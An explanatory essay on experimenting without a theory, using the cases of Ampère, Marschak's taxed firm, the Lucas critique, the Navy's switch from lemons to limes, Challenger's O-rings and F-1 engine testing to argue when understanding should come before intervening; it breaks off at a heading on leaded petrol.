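# Experimenting without a theory: unintended outcomes and the case for understanding before intervening

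## What it means to experiment without a theory

Experimenting without a theory means varying conditions to see what happens when nobody can explain the thing under study well enough to predict the result. Much of cooking, farming, medicine and metalworking developed this way, as people tried things and kept what worked. A familiar weakness of this practice is that someone who does not know why a method works also does not know when it will stop working or what else it does. This weakness is the basis for arguing that some interventions should wait until people understand the system they are about to change. A serious objection is that useful technology has usually come before the theory that explains it.

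### A recipe that works

A cook who makes stew from dried red kidney beans learned from her mother to boil the beans hard for half an hour before adding anything else. Nobody who eats her stew falls ill, but neighbours who skipped the boiling were sick overnight. The cook knows a *regularity*, a pattern she has observed but cannot explain.

A food chemist can explain why kidney beans need boiling. Raw beans contain a protein, phytohaemagglutinin, that makes people vomit, and sustained boiling destroys it. This explanation is a *theory*, meaning an account of how something works that lets one predict what would happen under untried conditions. The chemist can work out, as the cook cannot, that a clay pot will do as well as an iron one, and that a slow cooker on a low setting is dangerous even if it runs all day, because the beans may never get hot enough.

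Her *tested range* is the conditions under which she and the people who taught her have made trials, such as these beans, this kind of pot, and a strong flame. She could not list them all, because she does not know which conditions matter. She would probably leave out the water temperature, since it never varied in her kitchen.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a system, as opposed to watching it. The cook is only watching when she notices that her neighbours are ill. She intervenes when she cuts the boiling time to save fuel, and again when she buys a slow cooker, though she may think of it only as a convenience. The slow cooker takes her outside the tested range without any sign that it has done so.

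The chemist's account also rests on observed patterns, such as "boiling destroys the protein," which someone else can explain by the way heat unfolds large molecules. A theory, as the term is used here, need not explain every pattern it rests on, but it has to predict correctly what will happen under the untried condition that someone is about to create.

### Exploratory and theory-driven experiments

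Philosophers of science long paid little attention to experiments like the cook's. On what they came to call the standard view, experiments are for testing theories. The theorist derives a prediction, the experimenter checks it, and any laboratory work that came before the prediction is left to biographers. In *Entering New Fields*, the historian of science Friedrich Steinle (1997) described a different kind of work, which he called exploratory experimentation. Researchers typically turn to it when they have no theory, or lack even the concepts to state one.

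His main example is the French mathematician André-Marie Ampère. In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. Ørsted wrote that well-known physicists had missed the effect a few years earlier because they had left the circuit open, and the effect occurs only when it is closed.

Researchers across Europe repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe it, as Steinle recounts in the introduction to his book on the episode, *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016). Physicists were used to sorting forces into attractions and repulsions, and the needle's movement did not seem to be either. The apparatus consisted of a battery, a wire and a needle, yet a report could take half a page to describe where each of them stood in relation to north and to the experimenter. Even then the description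 covered only that one arrangement. These researchers were worse off than the cook, because they could produce the effect at will but could not yet state the regularity.

Ampère was forty-five when he began his first systematic research in physics, in September 1820. According to Steinle's reconstruction from his working papers, he spent about three weeks without a clearly defined research programme. In exploratory work of this kind, researchers change one feature of the set-up after another and record what depends on what, until they have a vocabulary that can describe the results coherently. The concepts that shaped all of Ampère's later work date from those weeks. From October he turned to precise measurements, with little success, and worked towards a mathematical theory of the forces between tiny elements of current. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*,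 places the main work on that theory, which Ampère called electrodynamics, between 1820 and 1826.

Steinle's account shows that exploratory work can be orderly, following guidelines that a historian can write down. It also describes how Michael Faraday, then a laboratory assistant in London, took up the same effect a year later, also by intensive experiment, and arrived at quite different concepts. Ampère had forces acting at a distance between bits of current, while Faraday came to think in lines of force that act only where they touch something. Physicists were still arguing over the resulting theories decades later. The same regularities can lead capable people to incompatible theories, and those theories may disagree about conditions nobody has tried.

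Steinle also insists on distinguishing regularities from theories, though philosophers often call everything above raw observation "theory". Finding the pattern in the lines of a spectrum was a separate achievement from explaining it by quantum mechanics. Likewise, the cook knows regularities that the chemist can explain.

### Which theory is missing

Exploratory experimenters rarely start from nothing, although Steinle's first formulation can leave that impression. Ampère, for example, knew a good deal about batteries and magnets and brought the mathematical habits of French physics to his work. In *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters (2007) distinguished between theory informing an experiment and theory driving it. He argued that theory typically informs exploratory experiments even when it does not drive them, and that exploratory and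 theory-driven experiments differ along several dimensions, some of which are matters of degree.

*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) compares two experiments on yeast. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford and her colleagues wanted to know why cells make more histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, as they prepare to divide. They had two candidate explanations, so they measured the one kind of messenger molecule that would help decide between them. In 1998, Paul Spellman's group studied the same cycle of cell division with microarrays, glass slides that register the activity of nearly every gene in the cell at once. The group had no particular gene in mind. They made about 400,000 measurements and found about 800 genes whose activity rises and falls with the cycle, compared with about 100 found in two decades of theory-directed work.

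Spellman's group still knew what genes do and what the phases of the cell cycle are. In Franklin's terms, the group had a *theoretical background* (the general knowledge of its field) but lacked a *local theory* (an account of the particular objects it was measuring).

David Colaço argues in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation* that even that is too simple. His examples come from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain and sets off electrical activity there. In 1999, one team tested the prediction that slow pulses to the right frontal lobe would relieve depression by correcting an imbalance between the two sides of the brain. In 2009, another team treated depressed patients with a deeper form of stimulation under four protocols, using different coils and intensities, to see which factors were associated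 with a good result. The second team was exploring, but it still had a local theory, since it had reasons to think that activity in this part of the brain affects mood. That theory was too coarse to predict which protocol would help. On Colaço's account, an experiment is exploratory when researchers use their theories to guide the work without testing them.

This correction is the most useful one for the question of unforeseen harm, because it shows that "without a theory" is incomplete until someone specifies what the theory is about and which outcome it fails to predict. Experimenters can have plenty of theory and still too little to predict the result that matters to the patient. The 2009 team could use physics and cell biology to explain why a pulse makes neurons fire, but nobody could use the same knowledge to predict what a given coil would do for a patient's mood. A drug company may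 know which molecule in the body its drug binds to and still learn about the side effects from trials.

Half-formed theories also affect where people look. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, describes a researcher who plans a study of behaviour largely by hunch. The researcher uses these hunches to choose which interventions to test, whom to recruit and what to measure, which limits what the study can cover before the first trial. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, want researchers to state such assumptions and discuss the grounds for them. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment. They also ask that exploration be thorough and include dull and negative results. Everyday trial and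 error seldom meets that standard. The cook's family remembered the recipe that worked and perhaps one or two disasters, so they knew little about most of the other possible recipes.

### Unintended and unanticipated outcomes

The harms that people cite against trial and error are usually called "unintended consequences", a phrase used for two different things. An *unintended outcome* is a result that the person acting did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. An *unanticipated outcome* is one they did not foresee. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote about unanticipated outcomes in a famous 1936 article, but in later work he used the two words as synonyms. The social scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that most of the literature has followed Merton's later usage and, as a result, has overlooked outcomes that somebody foresaw but nobody wanted.

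Sorting outcomes by both questions gives four combinations.

- **Intended and anticipated.** A doctor prescribes a painkiller and the pain goes.
- **Unintended but anticipated.** The same doctor knows that the drug may upset the patient's stomach and prescribes it anyway. De Zwart's political example is China's one-child policy. In 2010 the country recorded 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, and scholars often describe the imbalance as a consequence that nobody expected. He cites research by Susan Greenhalgh according to which officials did expect it, went ahead, and kept the subject out of public debate.
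- **Unintended and unanticipated.** Wikipedia's *Unintended consequences* (2002) gives the case of irrigation schemes that bring water to farmers and also spread schistosomiasis, a disease caused by waterborne parasites. Surprises of this kind can be welcome too. Pfizer developed sildenafil for heart disease, and men in the early trials reported erections; the company went on to sell the drug as Viagra.
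- **Intended but unanticipated.** De Zwart leaves this box empty, on the ground that nobody can aim at what they do not foresee. Trial and error comes close to filling it. A healer on her tenth remedy aims at a cure and has no particular reason to expect one.

An outcome can change category over time. The engineers of an early canal may not have known that they were spreading a parasite. Once doctors have linked such canals to the parasite, anyone who digs another has either accepted the risk or failed to look into it.

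The case for understanding before intervening applies only to unanticipated harm. If Greenhalgh is right, the Chinese officials already knew what they could have learned from a better theory of family behaviour. De Zwart suspects that people in power often find ignorance convenient, since it spares them from discussing what they chose. So a historical disaster can be counted as evidence for the argument only after someone has checked what the people responsible knew at the time, and popular lists of unintended consequences rarely include that check.

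### Merton's five sources

Lacking a theory is one of several reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Merton named five sources of unanticipated consequences, and a better theory would help with some much more than others.

*Ignorance* is the obvious source of unintended outcomes, since people do not know enough about the system to tell what will follow. A theory removes a good part of this ignorance, though never all of it. The chemist who knows at what temperature the bean protein breaks down still has to find out how hot a particular pot gets. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity as a separate source. That seems a sensible addition, because people can understand every part of a system and still be unable to calculate what the parts will do together.

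*Error* covers mistakes in appraising the situation or in choosing and carrying out the action. Merton thought one especially common mistake was assuming that what has worked before will keep working. The cook with her slow cooker makes this mistake. A theory is the natural remedy because it explains what her earlier success depended on, though it won't keep her from misreading the dial.

The third source, which Merton called the *imperious immediacy of interest*, is wanting a result so much that one does not consider what else might follow. In such cases the knowledge needed to predict the other effects may already exist, and even a better theory would not prevent them if nobody consulted it.

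*Basic values* work in a similar way. People sometimes act because they believe the action is right or required of them, without considering its further consequences, so a theory that predicts those consequences has little influence on them. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Believers who worked hard and lived plainly out of religious duty accumulated wealth, and the wealth then eroded their plain way of life.

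The last source is the *self-defeating prediction*, a public forecast that proves false because people react to it. Merton's example was Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer, which helped to bring about the labour movement that prevented it. In this case the theory is part of the cause. A better theory might allow for the reaction, but publishing that theory could set off another. The problem arises only in systems whose members can learn of the forecast, so it affects economics but not chemistry.

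Theory, then, can greatly reduce ignorance and one important kind of error, but no one can promise that it will prevent all unintended harm. An institution that is in a hurry, or convinced of its mission, may understand its own technology perfectly well and still cause harm it did not foresee.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the case for understanding before intervening runs as follows.

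1. Without a theory, trials support predictions only for conditions like those tried.
2. Powerful interventions create conditions unlike those tried.
3. Nobody can notice, trace or undo some of the resulting harms in time.
4. People can obtain a theory good enough to foresee those harms beforehand, at an acceptable cost.

Therefore, where all four premises hold, understanding should come first.

Premise 1 is a claim about inference, and it depends mostly on what "like" means. The slow cooker is like the old pot in every way the cook would think to mention. Without a theory, she cannot tell which similarities matter, so she cannot tell when she is facing a case that her experience doesn't cover.

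In Premise 2, an intervention is "powerful" if it changes the conditions under which earlier trials took place. A doctor who gives an antibiotic to ten patients learns about the drug and leaves the world's bacteria much as they were. When doctors give it to millions of patients, resistant strains become more common, and the bacteria in the early trials are no longer typical. Premise 2 does not apply to the many interventions that are not powerful in this sense.

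The cook's mistake with the slow cooker satisfies the first two premises but not the third. Her guests are ill within hours, recover within a day or so and blame the beans, so she goes back to the old pot. The third premise does apply to a healer whose tonic contains a little lead. Her patients feel no worse that week, but the damage builds up over years, and by then they have taken a dozen other things that could be to blame. Premise 3 is only that some harms are like this. How many are, and whether anyone can recognise them beforehand, varies a good deal between fields.

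Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. If the first three premises hold but the theory would take a century to find, or if people could find it only by carrying out the intervention itself, "understand first" is no longer practical advice. People must then choose between abstaining and accepting the risk, and the argument by itself does not favour either. What counts as an "acceptable cost" also depends on values, since people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much delay to accept in order to avoid a given harm.

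The argument does not require every experiment to wait for a theory. That rule would have stopped Ampère in his first week and prevented the work that produced the theory. An experiment with a wire and a compass needle on a table changes nothing beyond the table, so premises 2 and 3 do not apply to it. Under premise 4, we should expect most theories to come from small, contained experiments like this one.

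It is also no part of the argument that interventions nobody understands usually turn out badly. Merton warned against equating the unforeseen with the undesirable, and sildenafil, whose unforeseen effect proved useful, shows why. Waiting also harms people, because a healer who withholds a remedy until someone can explain it leaves them ill in the meantime. An honest assessment under premise 4 has to include them.

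## Why results from trials may not hold in new conditions

A firm with no competitors tries different quantities to find out how much to make. It earns the most profit at 35 units a week, but nobody at the firm can explain why. The economist Jacob Marschak used such a firm in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953) to ask how much people need to understand before they make a decision. With simple numbers added, his example is a good test of the first premise, that without a theory, trials support predictions only for conditions like those tried.

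### The firm and the tax

Suppose the firm can sell q units a week at a price of 100 − q, each unit costs 20 to make, and the government takes a tax of 10 on each. Weekly profit is then (100 − q − 20 − 10) × q, or (70 − q) × q. Its maximum is 1,225, at q = 35. The firm found 35 by trial without knowing any of this, and knowing it would not raise profit as long as conditions stayed the same.

Then the government raises the tax to 30. If the firm keeps making 35 units, it earns (100 − 35 − 20 − 30) × 35 = 525. A firm that knows its demand, cost and tax separately can work out that its new profit is (50 − q) × q, which is largest at q = 25. It can then earn 625 from the first week without a new trial.

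That firm knows more than it needs, because a record of its profit at every quantity it tried would be enough. It could take the old profit at 25 units, which was 1,125, and subtract the extra tax of 20 × 25 = 500 to get 625. Doing the same for the other quantities shows that 25 is best. The only theory it needs for this is that the extra tax falls on each unit sold. Some other changes would require more knowledge than this, and some would require less.

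| What changes | Best quantity | Profit there | Profit at 35 | What the firm needs besides its old profit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tax takes a fifth of all profit | 35 | 980 | 980 | Nothing |
| The tax per unit rises from 10 to 30 | 25 | 625 | 525 | The size of the rise, and that it falls on each unit |
| Buyers will pay only half as much | 20 | 200 | 87.50 | Its prices, separately from its costs |

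In the last case, the firm can't tell from its profit record alone how to respond to the slump. Another firm that could charge 150 − q, and whose cost and tax came to 80 a unit, would have had exactly the same record, but it should close after the same slump.

Marschak argued that the theory one needs depends on the change one has in mind, and that a little may be enough. The economist James Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim. Tjalling Koopmans, Marschak's colleague at the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute, took a stronger view. In a 1947 passage reprinted on the blog Uneasy Money, he attacked economists who charted booms and slumps without asking what moved the people involved, as though they were watching "the eruptions of a mysterious volcano". He went on to argue that nobody can draw conclusions for economic policy without theory.

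The example supports the first premise and also shows why it is hard to apply. A tax on profit leaves conditions "like" the old ones in the only respect that matters to the firm, because the same quantity is still best, whereas a tax on each unit changes the best quantity. A firm with no theory would see both simply as a higher tax, so it could not tell beforehand whether it would be right to carry on as before.

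### When people respond to the change

Government officials who have watched the firm make 35 units week after week may assume that its output is fixed, and expect a tax of 30 per unit to raise 30 × 35 = 1,050. But a firm that understands its business cuts output to 25, so the tax raises 750. If the officials then try a tax of 50, the firm cuts output to 15, and the tax again raises 750.

The officials had found a reliable regularity, but they destroyed it by acting on it. Robert Lucas turned this problem into a general objection to economic forecasting in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Forecasters at the time fitted equations to past data on spending, wages and investment, then used them to compare policies that no government had tried. Lucas pointed out that households and firms had made their past choices in light of the policies they expected. Under a new policy they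 would choose differently, so the numbers in the equations would change.

His best-known criticism was of the apparent trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In past data, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could create more jobs by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already explained in the late 1960s why this might not work. When prices rise faster than workers expect, wages lag behind, so labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. If a government keeps inflation high on purpose, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, so the extra jobs disappear while inflation stays high.

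Unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and many economists took this as proof of Lucas's argument. Keynesian economists were less convinced. They tested how much people's behaviour had shifted when policy changed, and thought most of the rise had other causes, such as the jump in oil prices. Lucas's argument does not determine how large the shift will be. If hardly anyone notices a policy, or if it resembles what people already expect, the old equations may still predict nearly as well as before.

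The Lucas critique provides a mechanism for the second premise, that powerful interventions create conditions unlike those tried. The firm's untried condition, the tax, came from outside, but an intervention can itself create one whenever those it affects have a reason to adapt. This applies beyond economics, since bacteria adapt to antibiotics without expecting anything.

### Carrying a result from one city to another

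A medical trial can mislead even when nobody changes their behavior in response to it, because the next patients may differ from those in the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers have mostly answered this worry by listing "threats", or things that could go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. They add that researchers look prudent when they cite threats but invite criticism when they state assumptions. They wanted to state the assumptions under which a result does carry over.

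In the main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure how well a treatment works in each age group. They want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. The diagram for this case shows treatment, recovery and age. One arrow runs from treatment to recovery. Another runs from age to treatment, because older people seek treatment more often, and a third runs from age to recovery, because age affects how well patients recover. A small square stands for whatever makes the two cities different, and its only arrow runs to age.

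What matters most is an arrow that is missing. No arrow runs from the square to recovery, which amounts to assuming that a sixty-year-old in New York responds to the treatment as a sixty-year-old in Los Angeles does. If that is true, the calculation is easy:

effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect on that group in Los Angeles × that group's share of New York)

Suppose the treatment cures 60 per cent of patients under fifty and 20 per cent of the rest. If half of the patients in Los Angeles are under fifty, it cures 40 per cent of patients there. If only a quarter of the patients in New York are under fifty, it cures 30 per cent there, and researchers can calculate this without running a second trial.

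Now suppose the researchers did not record age, but did record how well each patient spoke the language, which tends to improve with age. New Yorkers score higher. If that is because they are older, the figure of 40 per cent is too high for New York. If they are the same age and learned the language sooner, 40 per cent is right and adjusting it for language would make it wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which explanation is true, because both fit all the figures, so they need some other way of knowing why the scores differ.

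They also give a case in which conditions change over time rather than between places. A long trial shows that a patient's cholesterol is a good guide to whether a drug is preventing heart disease. Manufacturers therefore rush to sell other products that lower cholesterol, which changes the population in which cholesterol was such a good guide. The researchers can still work out the drug's effect without a new trial, but only if they know which link in the causal chain has changed.

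This method applies Marschak's maxim by showing which piece of theory a researcher needs to carry a given result from one city to another, though it does not supply that piece. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that deciding where the square's arrows go takes more knowledge than drawing the diagram for one city. If a researcher cannot rule out any of the arrows, every mechanism may differ between the cities and nothing carries over. A researcher with no theory is in that position, at least formally, even if the two cities are in fact alike.

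### Limes for lemons

In May 1747 the ship's surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. One pair had two oranges and a lemon a day. When the fruit ran out after six days, one of the two was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The Royal Navy began a regular issue of lemon juice in 1795. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Harriette Chick, 1953) reports that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 sailors with scurvy in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

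Nobody knew which substance in the juice was responsible. Many people supposed it was the acid, although Lind's own trial counted against that, because the pairs who took vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid had done less well. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, and that they worked as well as fresh fruit. Citric acid does nothing for scurvy. His trial seems to have confirmed the wrong theory, perhaps because his patients were also eating fresh food.

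The Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes in about 1860, according to Chick. The blog Idle Words (2010) attributes the switch mainly to colonial motives, since the Navy preferred to buy from British plantations. The change seemed minor. Sailors and officials already called the juice of either fruit "lime juice", and under the acid theory limes should have worked better because they were more sour.

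For some years little seemed to go wrong. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) points out that steam had shortened many voyages and diets had improved, so fewer sailors depended on the juice. A person can also live on a bad diet for four to eight months before symptoms of scurvy show.

In 1875 George Nares took two ships to look for the North Pole, well supplied with lime juice, and by the end of the first Arctic winter his crews had severe scurvy. This was baffling because the *Investigator*, which had left for the Arctic in 1850, had stayed almost free of the disease through two years of great hardship. An Admiralty inquiry reached no satisfactory conclusion. About forty years passed before anyone went back through the Admiralty's records and noticed that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice instead of lime.

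People reasonably concluded from what they saw that lime juice did not prevent scurvy, and then extended this conclusion to citrus fruit in general. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, men who ate fresh bear meat and took no lime juice stayed well, while those on the ship, who ate preserved meat and took lime juice every day, fell ill. Tainted meat seemed to explain the difference. As Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition prepared to sail in 1901, its organisers ruled out salt meat and worried about the purity of the tins. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011) reports that some doctors at that time still blamed dirt and damp, and that one had proposed too much acid in the blood as the cause.

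Experiments on animals resolved the question. Norwegian researchers had shown by 1907 that guinea pigs fed only on grain develop a disease like scurvy, which gave laboratories a way to compare foods. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (Chick, Hume and colleagues, 1918) used guinea pigs and monkeys, and found that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as fresh lemon juice. Preserved lime juice, the kind ships carried, was useless. Guly dates general acceptance that scurvy is a deficiency disease to about 1920, and the isolation of vitamin C to 1932.

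Armston-Sheret attributes the decline of faith in lime juice to storage and boiling, which destroyed much of the vitamin, while Chick stresses the change from lemons to limes. The laboratory results are consistent with both explanations. Fresh limes were weak against scurvy and preserving them destroyed what little strength they had, while preserved lemon juice kept a good part of its strength. Either way, the Navy changed something its experience had never covered, and nobody at the Admiralty seems to have known that the change mattered, so this case counts as unanticipated harm.

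A theory rougher than the chemistry of vitamin C would have helped. Chick retells a story of Lind's in which the Admiralty considered issuing dried spinach, and a Dr Cockburn objected that no amount of water would restore the juices that the leaves lost in drying. He could not have named the substance, but his rough idea that drying destroyed something was right. When Chick's colleagues tested dried cabbage two centuries later, it had lost more than 93 per cent of its value after two or three weeks. An Austrian army surgeon had learned the same thing when Vienna answered his appeals with a large supply of dried herbs and thousands of his soldiers died. Cockburn's idea would not have warned anybody about limes, however, because that required suspecting that the acid was not the cure.

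### The seals on the *Challenger*

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how NASA officials had reasoned from earlier flights.

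On several of those flights, gas had eaten into the rings or blown past them, which the designers had not expected. Because the shuttles returned safely, officials came to accept the damage as a normal part of flying. On flight 51-C, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three".

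Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor." When engineers design a bridge to carry three times the expected load, they include the surplus to cover unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because under the design the beam should not crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either. The damage also varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so nobody could rule out that the next flight would erode a ring three times as deeply.

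NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but most of it was an observed pattern written as a formula. The part about the heat of the gas rested on reasonable physics. To estimate how much rubber would be lost, however, the modellers fitted a curve to data on a similar material, with erosion rising with the heat raised to the power 0.58. Some of the points lay at twice the height of the curve, and others at half. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes that formed in the putty around the joint, and nobody could predict those holes. Feynman saw little wrong with such a model except "believing the answer".

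The air temperature at the Challenger launch was 36 °F (about 2 °C), 15 °F colder than at any earlier launch, according to the Rogers Commission. A rubber ring has to spring back to close a gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. Feynman demonstrated this slow recovery during a televised hearing by putting a piece of rubber ring into a glass of ice water, as the popular-science site Hayadan recounts. All the shuttle's successful flights had launched in warmer air, so even a careful reading of that record could not have shown that this launch was safe.

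Ignorance only partly explains the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the rockets, had noticed bad damage after a cold launch the year before, and they had a fair idea why cold might matter. The evening before the launch, they advised against it, but their managers overruled them. The relevant theory therefore existed in rough form, but the people who held it did not make the decision. Part of the failure is thus an example of what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest".

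Feynman drew a broader lesson from the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly that day. Engineers usually develop an aircraft engine part by part. They study the metal for the turbine blades until they know its limits, test bearings and other components separately on rigs, and assemble the whole engine last. By then they have found most of the serious faults cheaply, and if the engine fails they have a good chance of finding out why. NASA instead had the shuttle's engine designed and assembled all at once, with little preliminary study of the materials and parts.

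When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, the engineers could not easily tell whether the cause was a flaw in the metal, the oxygen around it, the heat of starting up or vibration at a particular speed. Testing whole engines to find the cause was extremely expensive. The engineers had found cracks after 1,375 seconds at full power, so they made that the limit for how long a blade could safely run, but later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds.

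Testing parts first lets engineers deliberately go beyond the conditions of flight. On a rig, they can heat a blade past any temperature it would reach in flight until it breaks, and so learn its limit before an engine gets near it. Parts that work well separately may still damage each other through vibration when they run together. Engineers who tested the whole engine did learn from it, since 13 of the about 16 serious failures Feynman counted in 250,000 seconds of running came in the first half. But they learned slowly, at great expense, and mostly about the conditions in which they had run the engine.

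### Regularities that carry over

A regularity can be useful outside the place where people found it, even without a theory to explain it. Feynman relied on one when he considered the chance of losing a space shuttle. NASA's managers put it at about 1 in 100,000, but he preferred the figures of a range safety officer who had counted past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair figure if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. The count used no theory of rocket failure, and it was far closer to the truth than the managers' estimate.

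Lemon juice has an even better record. In 1600 four ships sailed for the East Indies, and 105 men died of scurvy on the three that carried no juice, while the crew of the fourth, who drank it every day, stayed healthy. In 1794 lemon juice kept a crew free of scurvy for 23 weeks on the way to Madras. It prevented scurvy in the Arctic in the 1850s, and in 1930–31 it kept the explorer Augustine Courtauld in perfect health for seven months in Greenland on a diet with no other source of vitamin C.

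These regularities had already held under many different conditions. The rocket count covered many flights, including failures, and the question was about more rockets of the same general kind. People had drunk lemon juice in hot and cold climates, on different ships and with different rations. If trials have already varied the condition that is about to change, and the result has held each time, people can reasonably expect it to hold again, even without a theory. This limits the first premise. People can widen the tested range by trial alone, as farmers do when they sow the same seed in many valleys.

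Trials cannot show the effect of a condition that has never varied, such as the cook's water temperature or the cold on the morning of a launch. To expect the same result when that condition changes, people need a reason, even a modest one, to think the change will not affect the mechanism. Human bodies work in much the same way in Greenland and Madras, so a cure that acts inside the body will probably work in both places, while one that depends on local food or habits may not. Theories have also failed in new conditions, so having one does not guarantee that a result will hold. Some results carry over further than anyone wanted. For example, fine-tuning an AI model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

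The Lucas critique adds that a regularity is safer to rely on when nothing in the system has a reason to respond to its use. Scurvy does not adapt to lemon juice, so the Navy could give the juice to every sailor in the fleet without making it less effective. The second premise fails for even very large interventions of this kind, so size alone is a poor guide to whether an intervention is powerful in the relevant sense. Replacing lemons with limes took the Navy further outside its experience than giving lemon juice to the whole fleet had, though the change looked like a purchasing detail.

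## When trial and error cannot correct its own mistakes

The third premise, that people cannot notice, trace or undo some harms in time, holds only where trial and error fails to correct itself. The cook who trusts a slow cooker learns of her mistake the same night, but it took decades for anyone to work out what was wrong with the Navy's lime juice.

### Five conditions for learning from failure

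People who work by trial and error expect some trials to fail. They count on noticing each failure and doing something different next time, which is possible only if the failure meets five conditions.

1. It is survivable, so that they can try again.
2. It is visible, so that they know something went wrong.
3. It is prompt, so that they find out before they have repeated the mistake many times.
4. It is traceable to its cause, so that they know what to change.
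5. It is informative about the next trial, so that what they learned still holds when they try again.

The cook's beans meet all five requirements. Lime juice did badly on promptness, because scurvy takes months to appear, and on traceability, because sailors called lemon and lime juice by the same name. The least obvious requirement is that one trial be informative about the next. A government that has watched workers respond to one bout of inflation may learn little about how they will respond to the next, because the workers also learn from the first.

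A failure that is hard to see or to trace to its cause takes a lot of time and resources to learn from. If nobody survives a failure, nobody is left to learn from it, even if its cause was obvious.

### Exploding bombs in a rocket engine

Five F-1 engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each had an injector, a metal plate about a metre across, which sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through rings of small holes. In early tests the burning often became unstable. A pressure wave began to spin round the chamber about 500 times a second, drawing energy from the burning fuel. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports 44 injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, 20 of which became unstable in this way.

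On 28 June 1962 an instability blew both fuel lines off a test engine, which then burned up. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, a history of American rocket engines, ten more episodes followed, two of which destroyed the engine. NASA had no other engine that could get people to the Moon, and nobody had a theory that could predict whether a given injector would be stable.

That October, engineers began a programme called Project First to fix the problem. By September 1966 they had run about 2,000 full-scale tests for the project, out of roughly 3,200 in the engine's development. They tried fourteen patterns of holes and fifteen arrangements of baffles, the metal ribs that divide the injector's face into compartments.

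Spontaneous instability was hard to study because nobody knew when it would start, so the engineers set it off themselves. Within about a second of the engine reaching full power, they exploded a powder charge of a little under a gram inside the chamber. The blast caused a pressure disturbance about as large as the normal chamber pressure. They then measured how many milliseconds the engine took to settle. If it never settled, the pressure wave kept spinning until they cut off the fuel.

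None of the engineers' first three injectors ever settled. With baffles and larger fuel holes, one injector settled in an average of 183 milliseconds, though individual tests ranged from 10 to 530 milliseconds. Enlarging the holes again and making the fuel jets meet further from the plate cut the average to 27 milliseconds. Later, the engineers tilted the oxygen jets beside the baffles away from them, and settling times fell from about 60 milliseconds to under 13. The design that flew had to settle within 45 milliseconds.

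This programme met all five conditions, several of which the engineers had arranged. Nobody was on board, and a sensor shut the engine down when the burning became rough, usually before it did much damage. With the bomb, the engineers could trigger a failure on demand and measure it. Because the charge was always the same size, they could change one feature of the injector and compare the results. Causes were still sometimes hard to separate. Larger holes also slow the fuel, so researchers needed further tests to find out whether hole size or fuel speed mattered. Lessons carried over from one trial to the next because the next trial used the same kind of engine with one part altered.

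Project First also had some theory to guide it. Researchers at Princeton had found that the spinning wave depends on burning close to the injector, which suggested moving the flame further down the chamber. Others knew that baffles reduce sideways motion. The engineers could use this theory to decide what to try, but it was too coarse to determine which injector would work. Without baffles, combustion never settled after a bomb, whatever the injector's pattern of holes, and the engineers could only guess why. Three decades after the project began, Oefelein and Yang still regarded data from full-scale tests as the most reliable guide to designing such engines.

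### Leaded petrol

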